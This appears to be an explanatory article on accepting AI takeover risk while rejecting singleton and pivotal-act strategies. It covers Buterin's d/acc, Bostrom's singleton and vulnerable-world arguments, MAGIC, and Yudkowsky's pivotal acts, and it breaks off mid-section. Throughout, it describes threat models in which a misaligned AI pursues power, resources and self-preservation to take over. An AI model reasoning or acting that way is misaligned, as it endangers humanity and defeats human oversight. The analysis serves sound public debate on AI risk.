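# Accepting AI takeover risk while rejecting singleton and pivotal-act strategies

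## What the position holds and where it came from

Some people think there is a serious risk that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could take over and kill or permanently disempower humanity, but that humanity should meet this risk without giving any one actor control of the world. Their view may be called the pluralist position. They reject both versions of the remedy that much early writing on the danger proposed: a single authority over the whole world, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named a singleton, and one decisive action by whoever first builds a safe AI, which people in the field call a pivotal act. The best-documented holder of the view is Vitalik Buterin, the inventor and co-founder of Ethereum, a computer network that moves money and runs programs without a central operator.

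### The danger

Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly every mental task. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual reason for expecting it, which is that once computers can do a task at all, they seldom stop at the human level. In the board game Go, AI went within a year from never having won a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, so it is a limited guide to other mental tasks, but progress elsewhere has been quick too. Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, illustrates the pace with chatbots in 2024 and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, in 2026.

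A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers did not intend and that people would not accept. In an example Buterin gave in 2016, a superintelligent AI told to cure cancer may work out that the most reliable method is to kill everyone first. If it is forbidden to kill, it may freeze everyone alive instead. Each added rule blocks one bad method, but the instruction still doesn't fully express what its maker meant. An AI takeover happens when one or more misaligned AIs gain control of the world against human wishes, whether people die out or live on with no say in what happens to them.

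An AI that plans well will find some of the same intermediate steps useful for almost any goal, whether proving theorems or running a port. More computing power, energy and money would help it reach the goal, and so would staying switched on. This is called instrumental convergence, and it could lead even an AI with a harmless-sounding goal to seek control. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) gives it as a big reason for worry. He argues that it leads to conflict with people because the Earth contains a lot of resources and humans are a predictable threat to the AI's safety. In his view, nobody knows how to order an AI to love and protect humans in a way that won't fail in the first unexpected situation.

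The argument shows that a goal-seeking AI would have a reason to gather power, but not that AIs will pursue their goals single-mindedly or that an AI's attempt to take over would succeed. Bensinger and colleagues therefore argue separately for the other steps, including that superintelligent AI will very likely behave in a goal-oriented way and that its goals will very likely be wrong. Buterin calls the overall case a speculative hypothesis of the complex, many-step kind that deserves wariness, but he adds that it has survived more than a decade of scrutiny.

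### Two commitments and three questions

The pluralist's two commitments are in tension. If any competent group with enough chips might build an AI that kills everyone, it seems that someone must be able to stop every such group, and whoever could do that would be close to ruling the world. But if no one has that power, the groups will keep building. Buterin acknowledged this in 2023, writing that without a world government able to find and stop small teams working on their own hardware, "someone is going to create a superintelligent AI eventually".

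Much of the confusion in this debate comes from treating three questions as one: how likely an AI takeover is, what would prevent it, and who could be trusted with the means to prevent it.

Even people who take the danger seriously disagree widely about how likely it is. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, more than half of whom put the chance of human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, at 10% or higher. Bensinger and his co-authors, who write for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods. Buterin's estimate is far lower. In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity with a podcast, he said he had lowered his estimate of the chance of a terrible outcome from about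 10% to 8% or 9%, partly because AI had seemed to improve less over the past year than the year before. That reason now looks weak, and the 2024 figure is a poor guide to his current view.

What one should do depends on how likely AI takeover is. Wiblin pointed out that at one chance in a thousand it makes sense to press on for the benefits, that at one in two it would be crazy to, and that somewhere between 1% and 10% the right course is unclear. A higher probability also justifies greater sacrifices to prevent takeover, possibly including a gamble on a ruler one distrusts, but it doesn't make that ruler any more trustworthy.

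Wiblin and Buterin gave nearly the same estimates of the risk, but Wiblin was somewhat more inclined to accept central control as the lesser evil. He attributed this to growing up in Australia in the 1990s and 2000s, under authorities that made mistakes but meant well. Buterin replied that he came "from Mother Russia". Wiblin suspected that much of the online argument over whether rogue AI is a real technical danger was really about authority, and Buterin agreed. Neither man's upbringing is evidence about what a world controller would do, but it helps explain why people who share a forecast can disagree so sharply about the remedy.

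### The essay of July 2016

Buterin was interested in the subject before the current AI boom. On 4 July 2016 he published *Why Cryptoeconomics and X-Risk Researchers Should Listen to Each Other More*. "X-risk" is short for existential risk, and cryptoeconomics is the design of rules and payments that keep self-interested strangers in a network honest. Jaan Tallinn, a founder of Skype who had become concerned with existential risk, gave him early comments.

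Buterin claimed that AI safety and cryptoeconomics both face the problem of how to regulate something complex, clever and unpredictable with something simple, dumb and hard to change. On a blockchain (a shared record that no single party controls), dumb code has to regulate clever people looking for ways to profit from it. In AI safety, humans are the dumb part. In his comparison, AI safety has agents with an IQ of 150 trying to control agents with an IQ of 6,000, while cryptoeconomics has agents with an IQ of 5 trying to control agents with an IQ of 150.

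He granted that the problems differ, but the comparison obscures the most awkward difference. The people who write a blockchain's rules are about as clever as the people who attack them, and they can fix a rule after it fails. The people who hope to govern an AI system of this kind can't match its thinking, and a bad enough failure would leave no one to fix the rules.

The essay drew its examples from the DAO, an investment fund that ran as code on Ethereum and was then in crisis. A flaw in the code had let an attacker divert the fund's money, and Buterin noted that a rescue was still possible only because the fund's rules imposed a long delay on every action. He drew a general lesson about governing by deliberate slowness, and suggested that programmers could support this approach with formal verification, the use of one program to prove facts about another. They could prove that a system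 cannot take a certain kind of action in less than seven days, or that it cannot take one for 48 hours if a group of overseers votes to flip a switch, though they could not hope to prove that the system is honest.

The other device was those overseers, or curators. Some developers were moving towards funds whose curators had just enough power to rescue the fund from an attack, but too little to mount a seriously damaging attack of their own. Buterin likened this to research on AIs that people can safely interrupt. The curator is the idea in the essay closest to his later politics, because it separates the power to stop a harm from the power to rule.

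Buterin ended with what he called the "biggest lesson" that the crypto community could teach, which was decentralisation. He meant that different teams should build different pieces redundantly, so that a mistake in one system does not slip through the others unnoticed. This is advice about engineering, and Buterin was not yet objecting to world government. He even mentioned, without alarm, a group building a "world democracy DAO".

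Whether the advice applies to superintelligence depends on whether disaster requires every safeguard to fail or only one project to go wrong. Suppose five independent checks each have a one-in-ten chance of missing a fatal flaw. The chance that all five miss it is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. Now suppose five independent projects each build a superintelligence, each with a one-in-ten chance of going fatally wrong, and a single failure is enough for disaster. The chance of disaster is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Spreading the work among more groups therefore makes the world much safer in the first case but much more dangerous in the second, and much of the later argument about pluralism depends on which case applies.

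### Friends and money

Over the following years Buterin gave substantial sums to people who warned about AI. He had already given MIRI more than $1 million, some of it in a 2017 fundraiser, when he sent it 1,050 ether (Ethereum's currency) in May 2021. The gift was worth $4,378,159, according to MIRI's *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). MIRI's *Top Contributors* puts his total at $5,411,216, second only to the foundation Open Philanthropy among recent supporters.

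Buterin made a much larger gift the same month to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on existential risk from AI and other sources, though its size owed as much to a bubble as to conviction. The makers of joke cryptocurrencies had sent him enormous quantities of their tokens as a publicity stunt, assuming he would never cash them out, according to the forum post *how effective altruists influenced vitalik buterin to donate*. The institute's share was nominally worth $665 million, according to the encyclopedia entry *Vitalik Buterin*. He expected the institute to be able to sell only a small portion, but it reportedly raised about $500 million, according to the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC's account of his later explanation. In the same round of giving, he sent 13,292 ether to GiveWell, which recommends charities, more than twelve times what he sent to MIRI. The record shows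 that he took AI risk seriously for years before most of the public had heard of it, and that it was one of several causes he supported.

### "Extreme and opaque power"

*My techno-optimism* appeared on 27 November 2023, a month after the investor Marc Andreessen published a manifesto for faster technological progress and days after OpenAI's board had tried to fire its chief executive, Sam Altman. Buterin thanked Tallinn and Nate Soares of MIRI, among others, for feedback.

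He accepts nearly all the claims made by people who worry about AI. He argues that AI belongs with the events in which one kind of creature overtook another, as humans overtook monkeys, which are much rarer than inventions like the printing press and the telephone. In his view, climate change, an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war would leave parts of civilisation from which to rebuild, but a superintelligent AI that turned on humanity "may well leave no survivors", and even Mars might not be safe.

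Buterin disagrees with many of them about how to respond. His nearest example was the failed firing at OpenAI, where five people accountable to no electorate had made a major decision based on secret information and would not explain it until the staff threatened to leave. He complained of seeing "far too many plans to save the world" that give a small group extreme and opaque power in the hope that the group will use it wisely. He fears that AI could make a tyranny permanent, so a plan to save the world by concentrating power may itself cause a catastrophe.

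In place of such plans, Buterin proposed d/acc, a programme of speeding up defensive technologies that do not concentrate power. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential. He sorts technologies by whether they make it easier to attack other people or to protect oneself, and he favours protection that needs no large central body to run it. This approach was already known as differential technology development, an idea from effective altruism, the movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Buterin calls d/acc a re-branding of that idea with more weight on liberal and democratic values, and he accepts that some technologies will make both attack and protection easier.

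In 2023, the programme offered no answer to takeover. After discussing vaccines, secure computers and other technologies, Buterin admits that the list "does not yet address the big elephant in the room: superintelligent AI". In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) admired the essay for managing tensions instead of offering a total vision, but observed that Buterin rejects profit as a guide to which technologies to build without specifying what changes to markets would do better.

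Like Buterin, Allison Duettmann, Mark S. Miller and Christine Peterson looked for safety among many independent powers. In *Gaming the Future* (2022), they had already proposed addressing the dangers of advanced technology without a single ruler, through voluntary cooperation supported by cryptography and secure computing.

### How it differs from accelerationism

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement that celebrates the benefits of technology and wants them sooner. Buterin shares some of its complaints, such as that regulators delay life-saving drugs, and he describes d/acc as a more selective subspecies of it. People on both sides of the AI debate liked his essay. Wiblin thought it might be the only thing that both Andreessen and an account called AI Notkilleveryoneism Memes had ever shared with approval. He also put to Buterin the cynical explanation that everyone liked the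 essay because it took no side on whether to slow AI down. Buterin replied to 80,000 Hours that what people build matters as well as how fast they build it.

Pluralists and accelerationists are easy to confuse because they often oppose the same proposals, such as a world AI agency, but their reasons differ. An accelerationist who thinks takeover is a fantasy needs no plan to prevent it, and good evidence of the danger would undermine the main basis for that view. Pluralists already accept the danger, so they need to explain how a world without a controller would survive it.

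Since then, the sharpest disputes have been with people who also accept that the danger is real. Buterin has come to worry about how the Future of Life Institute uses his windfall, and Malwa (2026) reported his fear that its turn to political campaigning could prove authoritarian and fragile. In November 2026 he disagreed with Scott Alexander, a blogger he has counted among his heroes since his teens. Alexander had defended a plan in which the AI companies that care most about safety race ahead, use their lead to make one AI safe, and release it just before less careful rivals catch up. *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) makes clear that this plan is only a fallback and that Alexander still supports a global pause. Buterin granted that the plan was carefully considered and well meant, but compared it to an openly domineering call for one side to win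 the AI race. He wrote that the two functionally "amount to basically the exact same thing", which is that the good people must get there first.

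## Singleton: what counts as one and why some want it

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level". The word comes from set theory, where it means a set with one member. Such an agency has at least two powers. It can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory.

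The definition leaves open who rules and how well. A democratic world republic could qualify, as could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten, even if the machine enforced a few background rules and otherwise left people alone. A singleton doesn't need a leader or a headquarters. Bostrom allows that if all sufficiently advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together be a singleton. He also imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. Once enough people follow it and can tell who else does, the rest have an incentive to join. The code would count as a singleton if it directed behaviour closely enough to make the whole world act towards common goals. A worldwide taboo on building dangerous AI would fall far short, because people would still compete over everything else.

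In all these cases, humanity behaves roughly like a coherent agent, according to an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists. But a singleton can exist without humanity. LessWrong's *Singleton* includes one that obliterates civilisation when it comes to power, so a single misaligned AI that took over the world would also count. Some people who want a singleton under human control think the only alternative is one that kills them, whereas pluralists think a world with no singleton can last.

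### Governments, hegemons and head starts

A singleton could be a world government, but it could also take other forms, and some world governments wouldn't be singletons. Bostrom's example of one that wouldn't is a government of the whole Earth with independent space colonies within reach. A hegemon, the strongest state among many, usually isn't a singleton either, because even if other states give way to it, they can still arm themselves, form alliances against it or overtake it. An ordinary treaty is weaker still. It binds only the states that sign it, typically on one subject, and depends on them to enforce it.

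A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to take control of the world. The holder could use it to form a singleton but may choose not to. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Controlling the world is also harder than devastating it. An AI that could never have governed might still kill everyone with a plague, then stop running because no one was left to maintain its computers.

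The nearest modern example may be the few years when only the United States had nuclear weapons. In *Superintelligence 7*, an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant suggested that the United States could have bombed Soviet cities, built more bombs and dominated the world. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its army and most of its factories to the Germans. A third cited Bostrom's point that governments are risk-averse, so one with even odds of ruling the world or being destroyed would probably not try.

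An AI might turn a lead like America's in the 1940s into a singleton. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's view that many of the things that stop people from doing this would not stop an artificial system. Most people would refuse to stake everything they own on a coin toss that might double it, because the second fortune is worth less to them than the first. An AI that valued twice the resources exactly twice as much would accept any such bet at better than even odds. This applies to only one possible kind of AI, but it means that America's restraint is weak evidence about what a misaligned AI would do with a similar lead.

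### What a singleton could solve

Bostrom's main argument for a singleton is that it could solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would be better off if all held back but each has a reason to go ahead. A race to build superintelligence may be such a problem. A careful developer in the lead may have to choose between launching an AI before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. All the developers might prefer to wait, and a singleton could order a delay and enforce it.

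Arms races have the same structure, and they are expensive even if they never lead to fighting. Bostrom cites an estimate that the Cold War nuclear race cost the United States alone $9.3 trillion in 2018 dollars. He also worries about a future race to colonise space that would use up the resources there, and about a state or small elite that uses a decisive technological lead to take most of the world's wealth. He argues that a singleton set up beforehand might divide the benefits more fairly.

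His last example is evolution. If minds that run on computers can copy themselves, and some give up art, leisure and affection to do it faster, those minds will make up most of the population after enough generations, even if nobody wanted that and there was no war. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits spread, perhaps by limiting or taxing copies. This is a harder problem for pluralists than conquest, because a balance of power can deter an attack but can't stop a rival that only multiplies.

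Bostrom gave the case against a singleton in the same paper. If a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it and may have no way back, because there is no other state that people could move to, that reformers could point to as a better example, or that could invade or overtake it. Trying to create a singleton by force could also start the war it was supposed to prevent.

Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form a singleton. He was extrapolating from the historical trend towards larger political units, in which bands gave way to chiefdoms, city-states and nation states, with international organisations now added. The trend is weaker than it looks, because empires also break up and the world had far more independent states in 2000 than in 1900. Bostrom also noted that wider use of cryptography, the technology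 Buterin has spent his career on, might make some centralised singletons harder to form.

### The urn of inventions

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more specific reason for wanting stronger central powers. It compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial), and some have been grey (harmful or mixed). Nobody has yet drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom attributes this to luck, since people can't put a ball back.

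To show what a black ball might be like, he changes one fact about physics. A real nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. He imagines instead that anyone could make a bomb from glass, metal and a battery. A government that learned of this in the 1930s could ban nuclear physics, but students would wonder why and some of them would work it out. It could confiscate all the glass, but pieces would turn up for years. Some people would destroy cities out of hatred, for ransom, or just to see what would happen.

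The hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The default condition, which is roughly how the world is now, has three features:

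- States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives. Most are largely self-interested, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom then sorts black-ball technologies into four types. In Type 1, destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people are enough to cause it, as with easy nuclear weapons. In Type 2a, a few powerful actors have an incentive to do something devastating, as the nuclear powers would if whoever struck first could destroy the other side's weapons and escape retaliation. In Type 2b, a great many people each do a little harm for ordinary reasons, as with a much worse version of global warming. In Type 0, people misjudge a technology's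 risk and cause a catastrophe by accident, even if they are well coordinated. One of his examples is the 1954 Castle Bravo test, in which scientists expected an explosion of 6 megatons and got 15. If scientists had made a comparable mistake in 1945, when they calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, everyone would have died.

Bostrom puts the race to superintelligence in Type 2a because developers may have a strong incentive to impose a risk on everyone else. This fits if only a few companies or states can afford the computers, but the small teams working on their own hardware that worried Buterin in 2023 are much closer to Bostrom's example of easy nuclear weapons. The remedy depends heavily on which case applies, since a few governments can watch a few data centres without watching everybody.

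### Why he turns to policing and global governance

Bostrom describes four possible solutions: restricting technology, changing people's motives, policing individuals extremely well, and governing states effectively. He thinks stopping technology is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, but he favours slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Buterin later developed this approach into d/acc. Bostrom doubts that it is enough on its own if attack keeps its advantage over defence even once both are fully developed.

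Changing motives helps less than one might expect. If one person in a million would use a city-destroying weapon, there are about 8,000 willing attackers. Bostrom thinks halving that number might cut the risk by only 5% or 10%, because nobody knows how many attackers it would take to cause a catastrophe with a new technology. Suppose the number needed could be anything from one to ten thousand, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of willing attackers then prevents catastrophe only if the number needed falls between the new total and the old one, which has a probability of about 7.5%.

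That leaves policing and governance. Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a deliberately Orwellian "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones around the neck. AI monitors the recordings and alerts human officers, who can send a drone or a police unit. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. But even perfect surveillance at home can't stop a government from striking first, and a country that refused to police its people could shelter someone who kills billions elsewhere. For these cases he wants a global authority able to compel states.

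He also argues that the world can't safely wait for a black ball before building these powers, because the warning might come days or hours before the disaster and an agreement can take decades. During the Cold War everyone accepted that nuclear annihilation was possible, but governments managed only limited disarmament.

Bostrom stops well short of calling for world government. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. If it is true, that is a reason for more surveillance and global governance, but other reasons could outweigh it. He does not say whether they do, and he openly leaves most of the objections to others. He suggests starting with smaller steps, such as closer monitoring of dangerous biology laboratories. He also suggests that any surveillance system should need the consent of several independent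 parties before it operates, which resembles the limited curators that Buterin had admired in 2016.

The authority Bostrom describes would need a narrower mandate than a singleton has. It would have to prevent great-power wars and control races to build the most dangerous technologies, but it wouldn't have to set taxes. But anyone strong enough to disarm every great power could probably take over the rest of government too. Bostrom accepts that one superpower dominant enough to impose a solution in an emergency would satisfy his hypothesis. A pluralist can't accept this, because everyone else would have to trust that superpower not to use its strength for anything else.

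The economist Robin Hanson replied to the argument in *Vulnerable world hypothesis* (Hanson, 2018), before the argument appeared in a journal. He questioned an earlier step, the claim that technology is making it easier for small groups to cause mass destruction, and warned against relying too much on governance. His doubts are less useful to someone who already believes that AI takeover is a serious risk, because that person has accepted that at least one technology may be a black ball and has to say what should happen instead.

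### Councils, treaties and chip licences

The United Nations Security Council can order sanctions and authorise war, but it falls short of a singleton because any of its five permanent members can veto a decision, and it has no army to overrule them. Bostrom counts the United Nations as a limited attempt at world government. A stronger version is hard to get, as the UN's early history shows, because a state that can refuse a singleton will do so if it expects to lose control of it. After the Second World War, America proposed to put nuclear energy under international control. Dialogue Review reports that the plan collapsed when Stalin realised that the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted on the Council.

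Under the Montreal Protocol, countries phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The protocol is clearly not a singleton, because it governs one group of chemicals and can't defend its own supremacy, yet it solved a global coordination problem. Buterin cites it as proof that deliberate cooperation can work, and Bostrom concedes the example. But the case was favourable, because industry had safer substitutes and no country expected to gain world dominance by continuing to make the old chemicals. If superintelligence offers a decisive strategic advantage, the temptation to cheat will be much greater.

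A worldwide body that licensed AI chips would be harder to classify. It would be an ordinary treaty organisation if it could only publish violations and leave its members to respond. It would have the first of Bostrom's two powers if it could enter any country, shut down any data centre and defeat a government that resisted, and it would soon have the second if most wealth and military strength came to depend on AI. The practical test is whether a large country could leave and build its own chips. The same test applies to Buterin's later idea of temporarily cutting the world's available computing power.

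### MAGIC

The clearest proposal for a monopoly on advanced AI comes from *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023), which proposed that one international body should be the only institution in the world allowed to develop it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most of the mental work people do. The policy paper *Taking control* (2023) pairs the same body with a global cap on computing power, so that it could do its research without racing anyone.

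MAGIC would begin with a treaty, perhaps championed by the United States and China. Its members would ban anyone else from training an AI with more than about 10²⁴ arithmetical operations, and would make cloud-computing companies enforce the limit. Later they would track advanced chips in a directory and cut off exports to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. Researchers would work inside a guarded facility isolated from the internet, where they would first try to build systems that were as capable as existing AI and that they could prove safe. They would move on to more capable systems slowly and stop whenever the proof failed. All the members would share the benefits.

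MAGIC would not be a singleton at first, since its members would keep their armies and their power to tax, and could leave. Buterin thought that once the consortium had built a superintelligence, it would easily become a world government in practice, though one with few functions. By then it would have the only superintelligence, and any member that left would have none.

The design gives him some support. Hausenloy and colleagues recognise that better algorithms will let people build dangerous AI with less computing power, and they would lower the limit in response. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, the limit would have to fall about a thousandfold in ten years. Inspectors would begin with a few giant data centres but eventually have to watch much smaller computers with many more owners. The consortium would also have to limit access to its most advanced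 research for security, even if nearly every country joined. Hausenloy and colleagues write at length about secrecy and sharing benefits but say little about how the members could overrule the consortium, and they leave political feasibility aside.

Buterin's more immediate objection was that people don't trust anyone with such a monopoly. He ran nine small online polls on whether a corporation, a government or a multinational body should get a ten-year head start on advanced AI, or whether everyone should wait ten years. A majority preferred to wait in all nine, by at least two to one in seven. People who answer polls from the founder of Ethereum probably distrust central control more than most, so the polls are weak evidence about the wider public, but they do suggest that calling the body in control multinational doesn't remove the distrust.

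Countries can also share a project without claiming a monopoly. Popa-Fabre, Prud’homme and colleagues (2025) call for a partnership of "AI bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*. They argue that it could produce frontier AI and is essential to safeguarding sovereignty. Such a partnership would add another strong developer, which would make a singleton less likely but would do nothing by itself to end the race.

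### When a project becomes a government

An AI project could become a world government without anyone having planned it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), an exploratory note from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, explains how. Suppose the first project to build AGI can make it follow instructions. The obvious choice for who has the final say over those instructions is the project's governing board. If the AGI then improves AI quickly enough to produce superintelligence soon afterward, the board may have a decisive strategic advantage. It could automate nearly the whole economy, raise an army, disarm other countries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from catching up. The board might choose to give the power back, but no one could force it to.

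Forethought thinks an AI project is more likely to end up ruling the world the faster progress is, the longer it lasts and the less the project depends on outsiders. Who runs the project also matters. A private company is the least likely to rule, because its government has far more force and can monitor or seize it. A government is harder to check, though rivals could still threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until it shared its AI. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would face fewer rivals able to make such threats. By this reasoning, a body like MAGIC is the sort of project most likely to become a world government.

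Forethought still prefers a coalition, assuming that some project may end up in charge anyway. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or largest shareholders, whereas governments in a coalition can oppose a member that turns authoritarian. Forethought would limit control to democracies. It argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens gains eight orders of magnitude, and that including all eight billion people adds only about one more. It also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join. These figures concern who would have a voice when the project began, and don't show that those people would still have one after their governments had given the project a decisive strategic advantage.

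The rest of the design is meant to keep the arrangement from becoming permanent too early. The founding agreement would expire after some years, so that the members could renegotiate it with better knowledge. Each country would have a fixed share of the votes, weighted so that small countries didn't get far more power per person than large ones. The shares would be fixed because a country might otherwise gain a majority by creating digital citizens. Forethought holds all these views weakly, and says only that the prospect of world government counts in their favour, before weighing other considerations.

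Countries left out of the project would have good reason to fear it. Forethought warns that they might steal the AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the project before it finished. It proposes offering them a large share of the benefits and credible reassurances that the project will respect their sovereignty. But once the project is strong enough to rule the world, nobody outside it can enforce that promise, so the countries that fear it most have the strongest reason to act before then.

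## Pivotal act: one decisive intervention

A project that got far enough ahead with AI might end up ruling the world, whether or not it meant to. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, wanted the first safe AI to attempt much less than that. It would carry out a "pivotal act", his term for one large action that would prevent anyone else from building an AI that kills everyone. Humanity could then decide its long-term future without hurrying.

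### A deliberately strict term

Yudkowsky defined the term on Arbital, a website where he explained ideas in AI alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend). *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific* (Raymond Arnold, 2022) dates the page to 2015. Arnold only began to hear people discuss the idea in 2020, and it spread rapidly after MIRI released a series of conversations in 2021.

At first, "pivotal" covered anything that settled humanity's fate, including an AI destroying the world. But in conversation people nearly always meant ways of saving the world. Destroying it looks much easier, so the difficulty of a pivotal act depended heavily on which meaning was used. In November 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI, with Yudkowsky's agreement, changed Arbital's *Pivotal act* page to match ordinary use. The page now limits the term to "good events that upset the current gameboard", meaning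 those that settle a win or make one drastically more likely. The benefit should still be large a billion years later. An event that does comparable harm is an existential catastrophe.

Most useful actions fall far short of being pivotal. Arbital compares AI development to dealing from a deck in which a red ace is a good superintelligence and a black ace is a fatal one. Dealing continues until an ace or some other card ends the game. Raising the share of red aces from 10% to 90% would be pivotal. Raising it from 50% to 51% would be highly desirable but not pivotal. Dealing 1% more slowly would not be pivotal either. Arbital also lists curing cancer and proving the Riemann hypothesis as non-pivotal.

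An AI that copies fifty researchers' brains into computers and runs the copies 10,000 times faster would count as a pivotal act. Each copy would get about 27 years of thinking time per day. They might still fail to solve alignment, but they would be working much faster than everyone else.

The definition is strict because Yudkowsky expected researchers to stretch the term to cover work they already knew how to finish. For instance, someone studying unemployment among truck drivers might argue that it slows growth, that slow growth makes countries hostile, and that hostile countries race to build AI. But a strict threshold also excludes small gains that add up to a large one. If eighty groups each raised the share of red aces by one percentage point, they would take it from 10% to 90% without any of them performing a pivotal act. Arnold worries that vague plans don't add up to safety, however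 many there are.

A pivotal act also differs from a singleton, which is a lasting order with one agency at the top. A singleton could come to power without making anyone safer, and some pivotal acts, such as making people far more intelligent, would leave no one in charge. Arbital lists a world government with strong powers to monitor dangerous technology as only a borderline case of a pivotal act.

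### Why the first safe AI would have to act

Yudkowsky set out the argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022), a long list of reasons to expect that AI will kill everyone. He starts from a time limit, supposing that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. If the powerful developers all hold back, a weaker and perhaps less careful group will still gain that ability later.

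Building a safe AI does not make the world safe. In Yudkowsky's running example, a careful group succeeds, and Facebook's AI lab destroys the world six months later. So while only one or a few groups have AGI, they must use it to stop others from destroying the world.

People planning a pivotal act would want the AI to do as little as possible. An AI that shapes the whole future has to understand nearly everything people value, but an AI that does one job might need to get much less right. Yudkowsky's standard was low enough that he would have accepted an AGI that did the job with a less than 50% chance of killing over a billion people.

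But the task must be large enough to stop other people from building dangerous AI, which a safe mapping program can't do. He argued that if people could prevent every dangerous AI project with the abilities they already have, they could do it today without waiting for AGI. The AI would have to do something its makers could not work out themselves, against opponents about as capable as they are. An AI able to do that is dangerous if anything goes wrong, so he concluded that "There are no pivotal weak acts."

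Yudkowsky is right that a weak AI won't help if people lack a plan that only a superior mind could devise, but it might help if they lack evidence or agreement. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Paul Christiano (2022) granted that powerful AI has a good chance of irreversibly disempowering humanity, but thought the search for a single pivotal act misguided. Aligned AIs could advance alignment research, demonstrate the danger convincingly and take up opportunities that an unaligned AI might have used to grow, and none of these steps would have to be decisive on its own.

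It is also unclear how narrow a useful AI can be. Yudkowsky argued that nobody can build a system that drives red cars but not blue ones, because the skills carry over. The LessWrong user lc (2026), in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, replied that this had turned out wrong in the way that matters. AI companies spend billions on training for particular skills, and their models improve at those skills much faster than at others. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, answered that such training gets a model only a little ahead in one field, and that large gains still come from making it better at everything. Neither had figures for how much training in one skill improves the rest. If lc is right, it is more feasible to build an AI that is very good at alignment research but still poor at taking over the world. Such an AI would come close to making possible the weak pivotal act that Yudkowsky said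 did not exist.

Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check a plan produced by an AI much more capable than they are. Christiano thought this overconfident, because checking a solution is far easier than finding one in almost every field of research. He has a good point about research, but checking would be unusually hard in the situation Yudkowsky describes. A commenter on lc's post suggested that people might need months or years to be sure that a new machine would do only what its designer said. If rivals are six months behind, the act has to happen before they catch up, which leaves too little time to check it.

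### The act nobody was supposed to perform

The usual example of a pivotal act is melting all the GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI. The AGI would design microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the open air and destroy every GPU on Earth. Yudkowsky did not recommend this, and he called it a "mild overestimate" of the power a real pivotal act would need.

Yudkowsky also did not think this was the easiest act to align. The machines would have to find their targets all over the world without harming people or vital infrastructure, which would require getting countless details right. He said he had an easier act in mind but did not say what it was. He expected the public to find any sufficiently powerful act unacceptable, so he chose an example that he could truthfully say he did not plan to carry out. One reader asked whether this had ever reassured anyone,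 since Yudkowsky was also saying that the real proposal was about as extreme.

Using melting the GPUs as a stand-in for an act he hasn't named makes his case harder to judge. Readers can see why melting the GPUs would be hard to align and who would be angry about it, but they can't check the unnamed act for the same problems and have to trust that a much easier one exists.

In the same discussion of November 2021, someone predicted that the nearest government would arrest the team and put its AGI to other uses. Yudkowsky replied that he did not see how anyone would realistically get into a position to act, even with alignment solved. The best he could imagine was Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, making an emergency pact with Singapore. The other participant doubted that such a small state could keep an AGI after destroying a lot of other countries' property.

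### The year after

Suppose the act succeeds and destroys every GPU. The factories that made them, the designs, and the people who know how to use them would all remain, so a year later someone would be making GPUs again.

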